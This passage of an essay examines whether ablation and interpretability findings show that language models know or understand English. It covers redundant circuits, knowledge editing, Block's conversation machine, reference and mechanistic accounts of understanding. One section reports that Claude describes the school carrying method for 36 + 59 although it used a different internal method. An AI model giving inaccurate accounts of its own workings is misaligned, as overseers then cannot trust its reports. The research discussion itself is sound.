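$$(2.000,\ 0.004,\ -0.002,\ 0.006) \quad\text{and}\quad (2.000,\ -0.008,\ 0.004,\ 0.002)$$

which are almost the same. The first token therefore looks nearly identical to later layers in every text. This is useful for attention, because each attention head has to divide a fixed total among the tokens it can look at. A head with nothing useful to look up can put most of its attention on this constant token, which researchers call an attention sink.

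If we remove whatever writes the 1,000, the first token's numbers become (0, 2, −1, 3), which rescale to about (0, 1.07, −0.53, 1.60). Every later layer then receives values quite different from the constant it received during training. This could ruin the output even if everything the model had stored about France were intact.

Some of Qin and colleagues' other measurements fit this explanation. In Llama-3.3-70B, halving the critical units' activity raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1, and reversing its sign raised it to 26, while switching the units off raised it to 3.9 million. In the example, 500 or −1,000 would still drown out the other three numbers, but 0 would not. However, cutting the activity to 30 per cent raised perplexity to about 2,200, which the example doesn't predict. Qin and colleagues suggested a connection with attention sinks but did not test it.

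A model doesn't need massive activations to learn a language. Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion weights from scratch. Using a different arrangement instead of the usual rescaling reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 92, while perplexity was almost the same (10.0 instead of 10.1). *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that massive activations also don't form if designers give the attention heads explicit weights that do the same job. So a trained model may need its critical units for everything it writes, even though another model learns English just as well without any counterpart to them. Similarly, most English speakers depend on their left temporal lobe, but EG speaks English without one.

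### Several circuits for one task

Removal can also mislead when an ability survives it. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2, an early language model, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The model should give "Mary" a higher probability than "John". They described GPT-2 as a network of about 32,500 connections between components and searched for a small set that could do the task with all the others switched off. Then they searched again, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set.

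The two circuits they found have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96. Each circuit alone chose the right name every time. Removing either one from the full model cut its accuracy to about 46 per cent, no better than guessing between the two names. Both circuits pass the usual tests, since each is enough for the task and the model fails without it. A researcher who had found only one would probably have called it *the* circuit for the task. The model fails without either circuit, even though the other is enough on its own, because removing one also removes the 96 connections they share.

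Chen and colleagues ran the search 20 times. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. They narrowed these down to three connections that together got 87 per cent of the sentences right. Removing any one of the three from the full model left its accuracy above 99 per cent, while removing any two cut it to about 31 per cent.

Whether those three connections seemed indispensable depended on what Chen and colleagues counted as one task. The sentences came in two patterns, depending on which name came first. When the researchers treated both patterns as one task, removing the three connections from the circuits found earlier cut the average accuracy of those circuits to 52 per cent, and new searches that had to avoid the connections found no circuit that scored above 80 per cent. When they searched for a circuit for each pattern separately, they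 found good ones that used none of the three.

It is less clear that GPT-2 normally uses all these circuits. With 32,500 connections there are 2<sup>32,500</sup> possible sets, and a powerful search may find some that give the right answers even if the undamaged model never works that way. Chen and colleagues think all the circuits are active in normal operation. But their explanation is that with so many possible sets, different ones are bound to produce nearly the same result, which strengthens the concern that the search found circuits GPT-2 doesn't normally use.

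Networks can also compensate for missing parts. In GPT-2, certain attention heads copy the right name into the output. When Kevin Wang and colleagues removed them, other heads that had been largely inactive took over. Tom McGrath and colleagues named this kind of compensation the hydra effect in 2023. So removing a component shows how well the rest of the network works without it, but may reveal little about what the component was doing before.

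Biologists call it degeneracy when parts with different structures can do the same job. In 2002 the neuroscientists Cathy Price and Karl Friston pointed out that if either of two systems is enough for a task, patients who have lost only one will still manage it, so studies of brain damage will make each system look unnecessary. Degeneracy may help explain why people usually recover fairly quickly from small strokes in the language network. But recovery in people can also involve relearning, while the backup heads in GPT-2 take over at once, without any change to the weights.

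### The Donkey Kong transistor

These problems can arise even when researchers know exactly how a system works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers understand completely. They used an exact simulation of the 3,510-transistor processor from a 1970s Atari games console. Three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, stood in for an animal's behaviour.

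They removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game, so a researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that a particular transistor was specifically responsible for *Donkey Kong*.

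Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and one game may need an operation that the others don't. The game's program is on a cartridge, not in the processor.

The chip also shows the limits of a double dissociation. If removing one transistor stops only *Donkey Kong* and removing another stops only *Space Invaders*, the result can't be due to one game being more fragile, but neither transistor is necessarily specialised for a game. Likewise, a double dissociation between French and English would show that a model depends on different parts for the two languages, but not what those parts do.

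Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from removing parts if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation, such as one kind of sum. A game uses too many operations at once, and so does answering an exam question in Vietnamese, which requires reading, recalling facts and choosing among the answers. Unlike the chip, a brain or a trained language model often has other ways to do the same job, so removing a single unit rarely has such drastic effects.

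### Finding a fact and changing it

In 2022 two groups claimed to have found where language models store particular facts. Damai Dai and colleagues identified "knowledge neurons", units whose activity they could raise or lower to make a model more or less likely to state a given fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues, who made GPT-J say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, first looked for the place to edit. They added noise to the words "Eiffel Tower" so that the model could no longer complete the sentence correctly, then restored the normal activity in one place at a time. Restoring it in certain middle layers helped most in recovering the right answer, so they changed the weights there.

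The edit worked, which seemed to confirm that they had found where the fact was stored. But in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits in other places worked about as well. They argued that a successful edit doesn't show that its location was necessary, or even the best one.

Edits in other places can succeed by changing an answer at a later stage, or by overriding what the network has stored. Similarly, you can make a clock show the wrong time by moving its hands, without touching the part that keeps time. Meng and colleagues' restoration test may still have found activity that matters for recalling the fact. But activity that carries a fact towards the output need not be in the same place as the weights that store it.

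Later work also casts doubt on whether these methods find facts in particular. In 2024, Jingcheng Niu and colleagues used them to change a model's grammar and concluded that describing feed-forward weights as a store of facts is at best an oversimplification.

### The localisation fallacy

The philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, identify a mistake that people can make even after finding a mechanism that works well. They call a mechanism sound if it follows the structure of its subject closely enough to justify trusting its answers. One of their examples is a group of 28 units in Llama 3.1 8B that does ordinary sums and also works out which month is six months after August. Suppose that researchers come across sums for which these units stay idle. They might then reason as follows:

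1. In some cases, the model does a task using a sound mechanism, C.
2. In other cases, it does the task without using C.
3. So in those other cases, no sound mechanism is at work.
4. So in those cases the model doesn't understand the subject, and it may not really understand it at all.

Queloz and Beckmann call this the localisation fallacy. The third line follows only with the premise, usually unstated, that any sound mechanism the model uses for the task is C. The GPT-2 results give reason to doubt that premise, because a model can have more than one mechanism that is enough for a task on its own. The part-to-whole inference also rests on the mistaken assumption that understanding must be in one place, in that case a single elementary part.

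An idle mechanism can still be evidence. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that an answer comes from a sound mechanism, and that nine in ten sound answers come from C. If C never takes part in the other answers, finding it idle lowers the chance that the answer is sound to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2} \approx 0.29$$

or 29 per cent. If only half of the sound answers come from C, the chance falls only to 67 per cent. How much to conclude from an idle mechanism therefore depends on how often the model has another good way to do the task, and researchers seldom know this.

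### What a controlled removal establishes

A well-designed removal experiment can show that a system, in its current state, depends on a part for a task. Even this conclusion requires researchers to rule out simpler explanations for the damage. Setting a unit to zero may give later layers values they never received in training, so it is often safer to set the unit to its average activity. Researchers should also compare the effect with that of removing other, equally active units. Testing several abilities would quickly expose critical units like those Qin and colleagues found, and removing parts in combination can reveal dependence that may not show up when they are removed one at a time.

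The kind of error can also be informative. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to produce something like human aphasia in models. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia telling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They also gave it gibberish from damaged models so that it would learn to distinguish aphasia from the general breakdown that follows the loss of critical units.

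They then switched off each attention head separately and ranked the heads by how aphasic the classifier rated the output. They switched off more and more heads in that order until the classifier labelled the output as the type of aphasia they wanted, then restored every head they could without losing the effect. This worked in 38 of 42 combinations of model, speaking task and type of aphasia, and human experts agreed with 90 per cent of the classifier's labels. The heads whose loss produced halting, ungrammatical speech overlapped considerably with those whose loss produced fluent nonsense.

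Losing certain heads is enough to make a model talk somewhat like a person with aphasia. But the researchers searched for whatever damage would produce the symptom, so the result doesn't show that those heads contained the missing grammar or meaning. The effects also didn't carry over reliably to other tasks, so heads found with the Cinderella task may not matter in the same way for the sandwich task.

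Removing Chinese from Mistral-7B supports a similarly limited claim. Armstrong and colleagues' controls rule out the crudest explanations of the damage, so this model does depend on the removed units far more for predicting Chinese text than for predicting English. That would be true even if the units only helped choose Chinese characters, and even if another model handled Chinese without any units like them.

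## Does the argument support saying that an AI system knows or understands a language?

People who doubt that language models understand anything often object that a model only multiplies matrices (tables of numbers, such as the weights of a layer) and that nothing inside it understands English. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, quote the writer Cal Newport, who attributes ChatGPT's brilliance to "the relentless churning of endless multiplications", and several others who call ChatGPT a kind of autocomplete.

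The description is accurate, but the objection again relies on the part-to-whole inference. An equally accurate description of a brain would mention only cells that release chemicals and fire electrical pulses, so if the objection worked against language models, it would also work against people.

Cappelen and Dever call this mistake the "just an X" fallacy. A van Gogh is pigment suspended in oil, but it doesn't follow that it is *just* that. A sceptic might add that the arithmetic fully explains everything a model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that this begs the question. If "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has admitted that the model understands them, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed that there is no understanding to explain. A simpler reply is that a woman who speaks English would still know it even if chemistry explained every movement of her tongue.

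The Churchlands' point about neurons answers an objection to saying that a language model knows English. It doesn't support saying so, because it would answer the same objection for any complicated system. If someone claimed that thunderstorms understand English, it would be a bad argument to reply that no raindrop does, for the reason the Churchlands gave, but thunderstorms still don't understand English. As the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule showed, learning that no unit understands should barely change one's estimate of how likely it is that the whole model does.

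Any positive evidence that an AI system knows or understands a language has to come from outside this argument, and philosophers disagree about where to look for it. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace the disputes about these models to deeper disagreements about what language and cognition are.

### Knowing English, understanding a sentence and knowing the facts

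Some of the disagreement comes from confusing knowing a language with understanding a particular text or knowing facts about the world. A fluent English speaker still knows English if she cannot follow a clause in her mortgage contract or believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Someone who speaks only Polish may know that the capital is Canberra but not understand the English sentence that says so.

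When a chatbot describes a nonexistent court case in flawless English, the mistake is evidence against its knowledge of the law but hardly against its knowledge of English. Cappelen and Dever warn against inferring from poor performance that a system has no mental capacities. Young children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody concludes that they have no minds. But poor performance can still count against a particular ability. If a chatbot regularly wrote "the keys is on the table", we would have some reason to doubt that it had mastered English grammar.

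Current models rarely make such mistakes, and they clearly have most of the formal competence that Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues described. It is harder to tell whether they understand what the sentences mean, and most of the proposed tests address that question.

### Conversation

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging machines by conversation. In the version of the test that Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person in separate rooms, perhaps for an hour, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. This seems a fair test of knowing a language, because it is roughly how we judge whether strangers know one.

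Current models can pass a short version of the Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported an experiment in which judges held five-minute conversations with a person and a machine, then decided which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a human character, judges chose it 73 per cent of the time. But they also chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that looks for key words, 23 per cent of the time. If you tell ELIZA that your father is afraid of everybody, it may reply, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?"

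Block's objection would apply even if no judge were ever fooled so easily. He imagines programmers who list every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. It can respond sensibly to anything the judge says, but Block thinks that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

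Block compares the machine with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's play is brilliant, but we can't judge from it how well he understands chess. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He rules out some methods, such as looking everything up, but doesn't require the processing to be like ours. If friendly Martians turned out to think by quite different methods, he says, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

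Some philosophers reject this conclusion. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that the right relation between inputs and outputs is enough for a mind, whatever structure lies between them. Anyone who accepts this view has to credit Block's machine with a mind, which will strike many readers as a good reason to reject it.

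However, nobody could build the machine. Suppose the judge could choose from only 1,000 sentences at each of 30 turns, and the programmers prepared one reply to each. The list would contain 1,000<sup>30</sup>, or 10<sup>90</sup>, conversations, while the observable universe has about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Block's argument about what intelligence is requires only that the machine be possible in principle, so this doesn't affect it. But it does affect what we should conclude from a conversation with a real machine, which can't be working from a complete list.

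Søgaard (2025) points out in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that most language models can memorise only a small fraction of their training text, so they have to predict the rest in some other way. Søgaard thinks this requires a grasp of meaning. That goes too far, since a model could also predict text from shallow patterns, as ELIZA does on a small scale. A long and varied conversation is good evidence that a model isn't looking up its replies, but weaker evidence about how it produces them.

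### Contact with the world

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. In their example, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages, though it has never seen most of what they are about. It then cuts the cable and replies in place of one islander. The octopus can manage small talk, but it can't help when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks.

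The story has turned out to be a poor prediction about language models, because today's chatbots readily give advice about sticks and bears, although they were trained on much more text than the octopus saw. But Bender and Koller could say that a chatbot's advice is useful only to people who know what the words stand for, and that nothing connects the chatbot's own use of "bear" with bears.

Søgaard separates two kinds of semantics that this argument treats together. *Inferential* semantics concerns how expressions relate to one another, for example, that anyone who buys a car buys a vehicle. *Referential* semantics concerns how expressions relate to the things they are about. Søgaard finds five positions in the debate and adds a sixth.

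| Position | Inferential semantics | Referential semantics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes, because the model's inner representations are organised like the world |
| 4 | Yes | Yes, because the model's words come from people who used them to refer |
| 5 | Yes | Only in chatbots, which have learned from human feedback |
| 6 (Søgaard's own) | Yes | Yes, for either of the reasons in positions 3 and 4 |

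In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Mandelkern and Linzen argue for position 4. They say that the history of the text a model learns from may be enough to connect the model's words with the world. In one of their examples, Lucy has picked up the name "Peano" from other people. She has never met Peano, a mathematician, and her only belief about him is false. She still refers to him when she uses the name, because the people she got it from did. Cappelen and Dever take a similar view of AI systems in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), where reference depends on a system's relations to things outside it.

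*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that Lucy *intends* to refer to Peano. Someone can have that intention without knowing anything about him, so the example doesn't show that reference is possible without intentions. The dispute then depends on whether a language model can intend anything, which is no easier to settle than whether it understands.

The evidence for position 3 comes from comparing representations. In some models, the patterns for English words are arranged relative to one another much like the patterns for words in another language. Researchers have used this similarity to produce a bilingual dictionary without giving the computer any translations. They have also matched models' representations of words with other models' representations of pictures. Søgaard takes this to show at least *weak* reference, which connects words with another representation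 of the world. *Strong* reference would connect words with the world itself.

Søgaard points out an odd consequence of Position 5. Suppose that training on human feedback changes none of a model's weights, because the model was already good at conversation. The original and the chatbot are identical, and people make thousands of copies of both. Position 5 implies that only the chatbot's copies understand the words they produce. The problem with Position 4 is that even a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the right connection to human writers.

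This problem suggests that referring to things is too easy to be a test of understanding. Present models' words plausibly refer to things the way Lucy's "Peano" refers to Peano, but Lucy knows almost nothing about him. Emma Borg, whom Cappelen and Dever quote, accepts that language models' outputs are meaningful but doubts that it makes sense to say the models understand. Bender and Koller's argument applies less directly to models that have learned from pictures as well as text, as many now have.

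### Consciousness and biology

Searle would not have accepted any of this as understanding. He thought the words of a language get their meaning from people's mental states, which have theirs intrinsically. Cappelen and Dever quote his 1992 example, in which a man who says he is thirsty describes a real mental state, while someone who calls a lawn thirsty is only speaking figuratively. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" has a real meaning, but only because of how French speakers use it. On Searle's view, a language model has meaning at best in the way that the French sentence does. He didn't claim that only brains can have minds, but he thought any other system would need causal powers equal to a brain's.

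Cappelen and Dever question whether people pass this test either. Their example is Alex, who thinks quarks come in three colours. Alex could have this thought only after learning the words from physicists, so the thought's meaning seems as borrowed as a chatbot's. Even Alex's visual experiences get their meaning partly from how evolution shaped human eyes and brains. This is a good reply if "intrinsic" means "not due to anything outside the thinker", but Searle said he meant something else. He also connected real thirst with a conscious feeling, which Alex has and the sentence doesn't.

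If understanding requires consciousness, as Harnad also thinks, we can't yet say whether present models understand language. Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* argues that we don't know whether AI systems will soon be conscious or whether consciousness needs biological processes that silicon chips can't replicate. This uncertainty matters more for understanding a sentence than for knowing a language. Grasping what someone has just said may involve conscious experience, but people still know English during dreamless sleep. Searle could reply that a sleeper can wake up and be conscious. That would make the capacity for consciousness a requirement for knowing a language, but it leaves open how much of the knowledge itself depends on consciousness.

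### Judging the whole system by what it does

Cappelen and Dever think that most of this theorising starts in the wrong place. They start from the plain observation that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They then add ordinary connections: anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean, anything that reliably answers questions on a topic correctly knows things about it, and anything that knows things also believes them. By similar steps they conclude that ChatGPT has intentions and goals, and is a complete "linguistic and cognitive agent".

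They present this as an argument from evidence, not as a theory of what understanding is, so Block's machine and the Chinese room don't refute it. Someone standing over a corpse with a knife could be innocent, but we still have strong evidence that he isn't. Likewise, a critic who says that ChatGPT doesn't understand has to name something that people have and ChatGPT lacks, and show that understanding requires it.

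They trust the observation because people are very good at recognising minds. They estimate the success rate at well above 99 per cent, since people hardly ever think that a refrigerator has a mind or that a neighbour lacks one. ELIZA fooled people only briefly, whereas people have now talked with current chatbots for far longer.

But our success rate with neighbours and refrigerators is little evidence of how well we would judge a machine that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Until now, all the fluent speakers we had met were people, so we have had no practice at telling fluent speakers with minds from fluent speakers without them. Cappelen and Dever see this difficulty, and answer that people readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. That shows that we don't rely on bodies when we attribute minds, but not that we would be right about the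 creatures. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) partly agrees with Cappelen and Dever, but holds that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphising assumptions.

The further connections are also less certain for machines than for people. Cappelen and Dever argue that if Claude didn't know the capital of Spain, it would be hard to explain why it keeps getting the answer right. But an encyclopaedia also gets it right every time, and nobody thinks an encyclopaedia knows the answer. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes the more cautious claim that our ordinary way of talking about chatbots is a reasonable but defeasible basis for crediting them with knowledge and beliefs, and it recommends more care in attributing consciousness.

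The behaviour of present models is strong evidence for the narrower claim that they know English. They can rephrase a sentence, continue it, correct it and answer questions about it, on almost any topic, which no encyclopaedia can do. The case that they have desires and goals needs many more steps, and each one adds some doubt.

Cappelen and Dever's comparison with the knife also suggests that researchers should look inside language models, since they can. Police who find a man standing over a corpse will also test the knife for blood if they can.

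### How the parts are organised

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) look for organisation rather than a part that understands. They start from Wittgenstein's remark that one kind of understanding consists in seeing connections, and distinguish three levels of it.

*Conceptual* understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. The main example is Claude 3 Sonnet's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which responds to pictures of the bridge and to mentions of it in several languages.

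*State-of-the-world* understanding can mean connecting one thing with another, as when the features for Michael Jordan activate those for basketball. It can also mean keeping track of a changing situation, as the Othello network does. Kenneth Li, who worked on that network, compares it to a crow outside a window that hears two friends calling out their Othello moves. One day the crow begins to call out legal moves itself. The friends find two kinds of seeds on its perch, laid out like the pieces on their board. They rearrange some of the seeds, and the crow's next call is a move that is legal only in the new position. It would be hard to believe that the crow was only repeating sounds.

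*Principled* understanding replaces a collection of separate facts with a rule that generates them. The clearest example is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained on sums that start again from 0 at 113, as a clock starts again at 12. In this arithmetic, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. At first the network memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on all others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on sums outside that data rose to nearly 100 per cent. The training penalised large weights, which favoured a simpler method.

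The researchers worked out what that method was. The network treats each number as a turn round a circle with 113 positions, so that turning 55 steps and then 71 more ends at position 13. It does this on several circles that turn at different speeds. For the sum *a* + *b*, each possible answer *c* gets a score, which is roughly

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

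where *k* is the speed of each circle. The right answer scores 1 on every circle. On a slow circle, the numbers next to it score almost as much, so the network could easily confuse them. On a fast circle, they score much less, but some numbers farther away score almost 1. Adding the scores solves both problems. For 55 + 71, one circle with *k* = 1 and another with *k* = 20 give these scores:

| Possible answer | *k* = 1 | *k* = 20 | Total |
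|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 13 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

The trained network used five circles, which separate the right answer from the others more clearly.

The network had the same units before and after it learned this method, and they did the same kind of arithmetic, so "it only multiplies matrices" was true both times. No unit understood addition at either time, so a search for a part that did would have missed the change from a memorised list to a general procedure. Searching for such a part is therefore a bad test of understanding, but examining how the parts work together can be a good one.

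In their 2026 paper, Queloz and Beckmann argue that people who rely on AI can't avoid this distinction. A doctor who gets an unusual diagnosis from a model has to decide whether to trust it. Knowing that the model multiplies matrices doesn't help, because it does so whether the diagnosis is brilliant or absurd. A high score on medical exams helps more, but the score may come from shortcuts that fail on this patient. The doctor wants to know whether the model's processing reflects how the disease works. Queloz and Beckmann think that anyone who asks this is asking whether the model understands, even if they avoid the word.

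### A diagnosis and a sum

One of their examples comes from Jack Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers described to Claude a woman 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. Claude's first choice was disturbed vision and its second was protein in the urine.

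Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the question didn't mention. Claude could have gone straight from words like "headache" to words that often appear near them in medical texts, or it could have first identified the disease and then recalled its other symptoms. The researchers traced which features activated which and found that it did the second. The symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, along with some for a rival diagnosis, bile duct disease. The preeclampsia features then activated those for the missing symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude's first choice changed to loss of appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis.

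This evidence covers one answer from one small model, and the tracing method only approximates the model's processing. But it shows what a useful finding would look like. Queloz and Beckmann build their definition of understanding on such cases. By their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if it has sound circuitry for the task, activates and correctly applies that circuitry in that case, and has its output controlled by it. Circuitry is sound if it follows the structure of the subject.

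A model can fail any of these conditions, and its answers may not show which. One network trained on taxi routes through Manhattan sometimes gave directions that were impossible on the real streets, and the researchers who built it concluded that it had no proper map. Beckmann and Queloz, with André Freitas, later recovered an accurate map from its activity. The network made errors because it lost track of the taxi's position on unusually long or indirect routes. Other models contain circuitry that correctly distinguishes valid from invalid arguments, but that circuitry doesn't always control the answer. These models are less likely to accept a valid argument if it starts from "All apples are vegetations" than if it starts from "All apples are edible fruits".

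Correct answers can also be misleading evidence of understanding. Researchers trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and it did so reliably. But it relied partly on the names of actors who tended to appear in positive or negative reviews, so changing an actor's name often changed the classification.

Queloz and Beckmann therefore separate the *depth* of a model's understanding, which is how accurate and general its circuitry is, from its *hold*, which is how reliably that circuitry determines what the model does. A model with shallow understanding may get the same exam results as one with deep understanding that often doesn't determine its answers. To improve, the first needs to learn more about the subject, while the second needs to make better use of what it has already learned, perhaps just by working through its answers at greater length.

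Their other main example is the sum 36 + 59. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two pathways to solve it, rather than the method children learn at school. One estimates that the answer is somewhere near 92, while the other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. The rough estimate is half of a method that gives an exact answer, but a researcher who had found only the first pathway might have concluded that the model was guessing.

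But when someone asks Claude how it got 95, it describes the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method is correct, but it isn't the one Claude used. In people, being able to explain a method and being able to use it usually go together. In a language model, they may depend on separate circuitry, so Queloz and Beckmann think we should say which task a model understands and not assume that it understands others. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. But it then ended the third line of such a poem with "soft", where it needed a rhyme for "out". When asked, it correctly said that the two words don't rhyme.

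People who know a language often can't explain accurately how they use it. Most English speakers say "a big red bus" and never "a red big bus", but few can explain why, and those who try may give a rule that plays no part in how they speak. Nobody thinks this makes them worse at English. The sum example therefore gives us reason to distrust what Claude says about its own workings, but little reason to doubt what it can do. The poem example is different because the model failed to do what it had explained.

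The definition also applies to English grammar. The circuits that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement largely control the choice of verb form, so they are good candidates for sound circuitry on the sentences tested. Nobody has found such circuits for more than a small part of English, or traced all of a leading commercial model's processing.

### Is good organisation enough?

Cappelen and Dever are much more willing to say that ChatGPT understands, but they doubt that looking inside it will help to show this. They argue that finding the right mechanism isn't necessary. If a speaker produces sentences by rough shortcuts, and a linguist corrects her whenever they go wrong, her sentences will in time conform to the rules of grammar. Cappelen and Dever would say that she follows those rules, although a scan of her brain would find only the shortcuts. This is a reason not to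 conclude too much from failing to find a mechanism, but it doesn't show that nothing inside a system could count against understanding. If engineers opened a chatbot and found Block's list of conversations, most people who had thought it understood language would change their minds.

Cappelen and Dever also deny that finding a mechanism is sufficient. Researchers may find that part of an image-recognition network responds most strongly to a certain arrangement of pixels, and call that part a dog-snout detector. But the snout is the researchers' interpretation of the pixels. Similarly, if a pattern of neurons shaped like Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, that wouldn't mean you were thinking about Argentina.

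The preeclampsia experiment partly answers this, because it didn't rely only on a label. Suppressing the features changed the answer as one would expect if they stood for the disease. Searle would still say that the features are just more symbols, which the researchers interpret. Queloz and Beckmann require an independently warranted interpretation, and the more a system's successes and failures depend on whether its features fit the world, the harder it is to call the interpretation arbitrary. The experiment shows that the features carry information about the disease and that the model uses it, but someone who thinks that understanding is a conscious state will want more evidence than that.

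A pocket calculator raises a different problem. It contains circuitry that follows the structure of addition, gets almost every sum right and controls the display. If Queloz and Beckmann's definition covered calculators, it would imply that they understand addition, and few people would agree. One could answer that a calculator understands only in a very narrow scope, or that understanding also requires connections with other things one knows, which the diagnosis has and the calculator's sum lacks. The definition was meant to help people decide when to trust a model's answers, and we do trust calculators, but being trustworthy in this way may not be enough for understanding.

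Other critics think that language models have the wrong kind of organisation. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, who reported the failed rhyme, call such cases "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Melanie Mitchell has suggested that a system that relies on many rules of thumb may not really understand. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people look for a few simple principles partly because they can't keep a thousand rules of thumb in mind at once, whereas a language model can use that many. Their reply is fair where the rules of thumb combine into a reliable method, as in 36 + 59, but it doesn't help with the film reviews, where the shortcut fails when someone changes the actor's name.

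Even the diagnosis leaves room for doubt about what Claude understands. Its features for preeclampsia may reflect only how doctors write about the disease, and a person who knew only that would not understand much medicine. But a large part of knowing the word "preeclampsia" is knowing how people use it, what they take it to imply and which sentences it belongs in. So the same findings can be stronger evidence that a model knows English than that it understands what it is talking about.
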